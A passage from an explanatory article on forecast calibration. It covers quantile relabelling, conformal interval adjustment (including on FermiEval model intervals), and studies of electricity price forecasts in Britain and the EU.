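The new p-quantile is then the old quantile whose coverage was p. Narrow's coverage at level q is Φ(z/2), where z is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution. This equals 10% when z/2 is −1.28, so z is −2.56 and q is 0.5%. Narrow's stated 0.5% quantile, a return of −2.56%, therefore becomes its new 10% quantile, which is the same as Correct's 10% quantile.

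| Level wanted | Narrow's level with that coverage | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00016% | −4.65% |
| 5% | 0.05% | −3.29% |
| 10% | 0.5% | −2.56% |
| 25% | 8.9% | −1.35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 91.1% | +1.35% |
| 90% | 99.5% | +2.56% |

Recalibration corrects the forecast at every quantile. For a return of y percent, Narrow's F(y) is Φ(y), so R(F(y)) is Φ(y/2), which is Correct's distribution. The forecast chance of a price rise is 50% both before and after recalibration.

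In practice, R is an estimate. In the table of PIT values, which has only ten returns, Narrow's smallest value is 0.001, for the day the share lost 3%. One outcome in ten fell at or below that level, so recalibrating on these returns relabels the level as 10% and puts the new 10% quantile at −3.0% instead of −2.56%. Even with 100 independent days, the coverage of the new 10% quantile would typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

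Recalibrating the tails is even harder. Narrow's new 1% quantile is its old quantile for a probability of about 1 in 600,000, and few models give meaningful numbers that far out. Many time-series models output only quantiles from 10% to 90%. If Narrow did that, relabelling would turn its 10% quantile into a 26% quantile, and the user would have to extrapolate to get a new 10% quantile. The study of 14 models found that different recalibration methods gave similar results at the levels they were fitted to and differed mainly in the tails.

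Kuleshov and colleagues tested their method on eight small datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. For a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own parameters, the calibration error fell on all eight, by about three-quarters on average. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on the other two. They note that the method needs plenty of data, and that the examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the new cases. Prices and weather rarely meet that last requirement.

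### What one relabelling cannot reach

The method applies the same curve R to every forecast, so it cannot fix errors that differ from one forecast to another. For the forecaster who swaps the standard deviations of calm days (1%) and turbulent days (3%), the method relabels the 0.6% quantile as the 10% quantile. Exactly 10% of all returns then fall below it, and the other relabelled quantiles are also correct overall. But 20% of returns fall below the new 10% quantile on turbulent days and almost none on calm days, because the forecaster still has the two standard deviations swapped.

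The study of 14 time-series models measured how much relabelling reduces each type of error. For each task, it fitted R to the earliest 20% of the forecast dates and tested it on the later ones. Pooled error fell by 37%, per-horizon error by 19% and conditional error by 15%. Relabelling helped most when a model's error came mainly from a wrong overall spread. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

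A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the order.

- Pooled error can always fall to zero, as long as pooled coverage changes smoothly with the level. This is the error that the method is designed to remove.
- Per-horizon error cannot fall below half of the difference between the original per-horizon and pooled errors, whatever curve the user chooses.
- Conditional error can rise. In some artificial cases, every curve that removes the pooled error raises the conditional error by almost 50 points.

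The second limit appears in the two-day example, where the 10% quantile has coverage of 5% on the first day and 15% on the second. Relabelling must use the same replacement level for both days. A lower quantile brings the second day closer to 10% but cannot increase the first day's coverage, so at best the second day reaches 10% while the first stays at 5%. The average error is then 2.5 points, half of the original 5. A higher quantile has the same limit, with the days reversed.

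The rise in conditional error is harder to explain. One possible cause is that relabelling changes which forecasts are grouped together. If a model states the same median every day, all its forecasts form one group, and errors on different kinds of day cancel. If relabelling then replaces the median with the old 51% quantile, and that quantile varies from day to day, the forecasts split into several groups and the errors no longer cancel.

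Drift in the data over time also limited the gains in the experiments. Fitting R to randomly chosen dates instead of the earliest ones reduced pooled error by 67% rather than 37%, but a real forecaster cannot do this because it would require future outcomes. Per-horizon error improved in only 62% of the pairs of model and task, so recalibration is not a safe default for a model that is already close to calibrated. In the two pairs with errors at pollution peaks and in congestion, the part of the error that appeared only after grouping by the stated quantile fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 points and from 4.0 to 3.8.

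Still, the method can be useful where the spread is wrong overall. In forecasts of daily traffic in Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of the later outcomes. Relabelling with the earliest dates raised coverage to 91%.

### Conformal adjustment

Conformal methods start from the interval instead of the distribution. They measure how far past outcomes fell outside a model's intervals, and widen new intervals by enough to have covered the required share. Epstein and colleagues used a standard version on FermiEval:

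1. Ask the model for intervals on n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate a score, the distance by which the answer falls outside the interval. If the answer is inside, the score is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer end.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a stated probability c, take the score in position c × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this amount to both ends of every new interval. (If the amount is negative, the interval shrinks.)

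With 500 calibration questions and a 99% interval, the position is 0.99 × 501, rounded up to 496, so the fifth-largest score sets the adjustment.

The method's guarantee holds even if the original intervals are very bad. It assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, so that any order of the n + 1 questions is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. With n = 500, the chance that it is among the 496 smallest of the 501 scores is 99.0%, and in all those cases the widened interval contains the answer. Guaranteeing a high probability takes a large enough calibration set, at least 99 questions for 99%. With only 50, step 3 would need the 51st smallest of 50 scores, so no finite interval has a 99% guarantee.

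On FermiEval's 500 test questions, the adjustment brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. It also lowered their average interval score, which penalises width and the distance of any miss, by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, where the original intervals were furthest from their target. The training and test questions came from the same competition, so the guarantee's condition was reasonable there. Future news events, however, may differ from past ones in ways that quiz questions do not.

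The guarantee usually covers one interval at a time. If we adjust Narrow's 80% interval, it grows from ±1.28% to ±2.56% and contains 80% of returns, but the 50% interval stays at ±0.67% and still contains only 26%. The user could adjust that one too, with another set of scores, but when intervals are adjusted separately, a 90% interval can end up inside an 80% one. Relabelling avoids this because it corrects the whole distribution with one curve that never decreases.

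Like relabelling, the standard version adjusts every forecast in the same way. Coverage is right on average over questions, so the adjusted intervals can be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. Adding the same amount to both ends can also leave outcomes falling beyond one end more often than the other, as it did for the Texas grid's reserves.

### Price spikes on the British power market

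In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) compared two remedies, a conformal correction and a combination of several models. They forecast the price of electricity in Great Britain for each hour of the following day, using only information available before the auction. The test covered all 8,759 hours of 2025. The median price was about £81 per megawatt-hour, but the price exceeded £200 in 52 hours and peaked at £620.

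Over the year, two of their models, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) and a quantile regression forest (an average of many decision trees), had CRPS scores of 5.59 and 5.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LSTM's 90% intervals contained 89.5% of all prices and the forest's 91.7%, so both would have passed a coverage check. Among prices above £200, however, the LSTM's intervals contained 12% and the forest's 71%.

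This is probably because of how the models are built. The forest forms each forecast distribution from past prices under similar conditions, so a spike that has happened before stays in the distribution. However, the forest cannot forecast a price higher than any in its training data. The LSTM learns a smooth function from examples in which spikes are very rare, and its upper quantiles stay close to ordinary prices.

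Agrawal and O'Sullivan then applied two conformal corrections to the LSTM's intervals, each adjusting the lower and upper ends separately. They based one on errors from the second half of 2024 and kept it fixed throughout the test year. They updated the other every day using the most recent 60 days. They also combined the LSTM, the forest and a standard regression benchmark by quantile regression averaging. For each quantile level, this method finds the weighted sum of the models' quantiles that would have had the lowest pinball loss on past forecasts. They updated the weights every week.

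| 90% interval | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, prices above £200 | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.5% | 12% | £32.5 | 51.2 |
| LSTM with fixed correction | 91.2% | 12% | £34.3 | 51.3 |
| LSTM with rolling correction | 90.0% | 19% | £34.1 | 51.7 |
| Forest | 91.7% | 71% | £36.6 | 47.8 |
| Combination of three models | 90.0% | 65% | £32.8 | 44.1 |

The rolling correction brought overall coverage to 90.0%, as intended, and balanced the misses, with 4.8% of prices below the interval and 5.2% above. It also raised the coverage of the LSTM's 80% intervals, which were too narrow, from 77.8% to 80.1%. But in the hours when the price was above £200, coverage rose only from 12% (6 hours) to 19% (10 hours).

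There was no reason for the correction to do better. A calibrated 90% interval may miss 5% of prices on the high side, which is about 438 hours a year, and missing all 52 spikes would use only an eighth of that allowance. The correction also moves each end of the interval by the same number of pounds in every hour of a given day. It widened the intervals by £1.6 on average, which makes little difference when the price is more than £100 above normal.

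Combining the models raised coverage in the 52 hours above £200 to 65%, or about 34 hours, with intervals only £0.3 wider than the LSTM's. The weights favoured the forest in the tails and the LSTM in the middle, so the intervals widened mainly when the forest predicted a spike. The CRPS improved to 5.14. Most of the gain in the spikes came from the forest, since combining only the LSTM and the forest gave the same 65% coverage.

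These percentages are rough, because they come from only 52 hours, and high prices cluster, so the hours are not independent. Agrawal and O'Sullivan, like Pratap, also grouped the hours by the price that occurred, so even an ideal forecaster would cover less than 90% of the prices above £200. A forecaster who always predicted high prices would do well on those hours. The combination had narrow intervals and the best score over the whole year, so it did not get its result that way.

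### Calibration as a training target

A developer could train a model to have the right coverage instead of correcting it afterwards. In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) tried this on hourly EU electricity prices. They compared the ordinary pinball loss with a loss that moves the quantiles up or down when their coverage is wrong and also penalises wide intervals.

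The special loss did worse than the pinball loss, with a CRPS of 21.74 against 16.87 and a calibration error of 0.273 against 0.107. Requiring the right coverage within groups of similar weekdays and hours made no difference. One possible reason is that the behaviour of electricity prices changes over time, so coverage during training is a poor guide to coverage later. The different models may also explain part of the gap, because the pinball version fitted a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile, while the other used a small neural network.

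In a second experiment, Lettner and colleagues changed only the scoring rule used to train a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one. Training on the CRPS instead of the logarithmic score reduced the calibration error from 0.219 to 0.145 and the CRPS from 31.51 to 24.87. The PIT histograms still showed clear signs of bias or overconfidence, and the pinball-loss model remained better on both measures.
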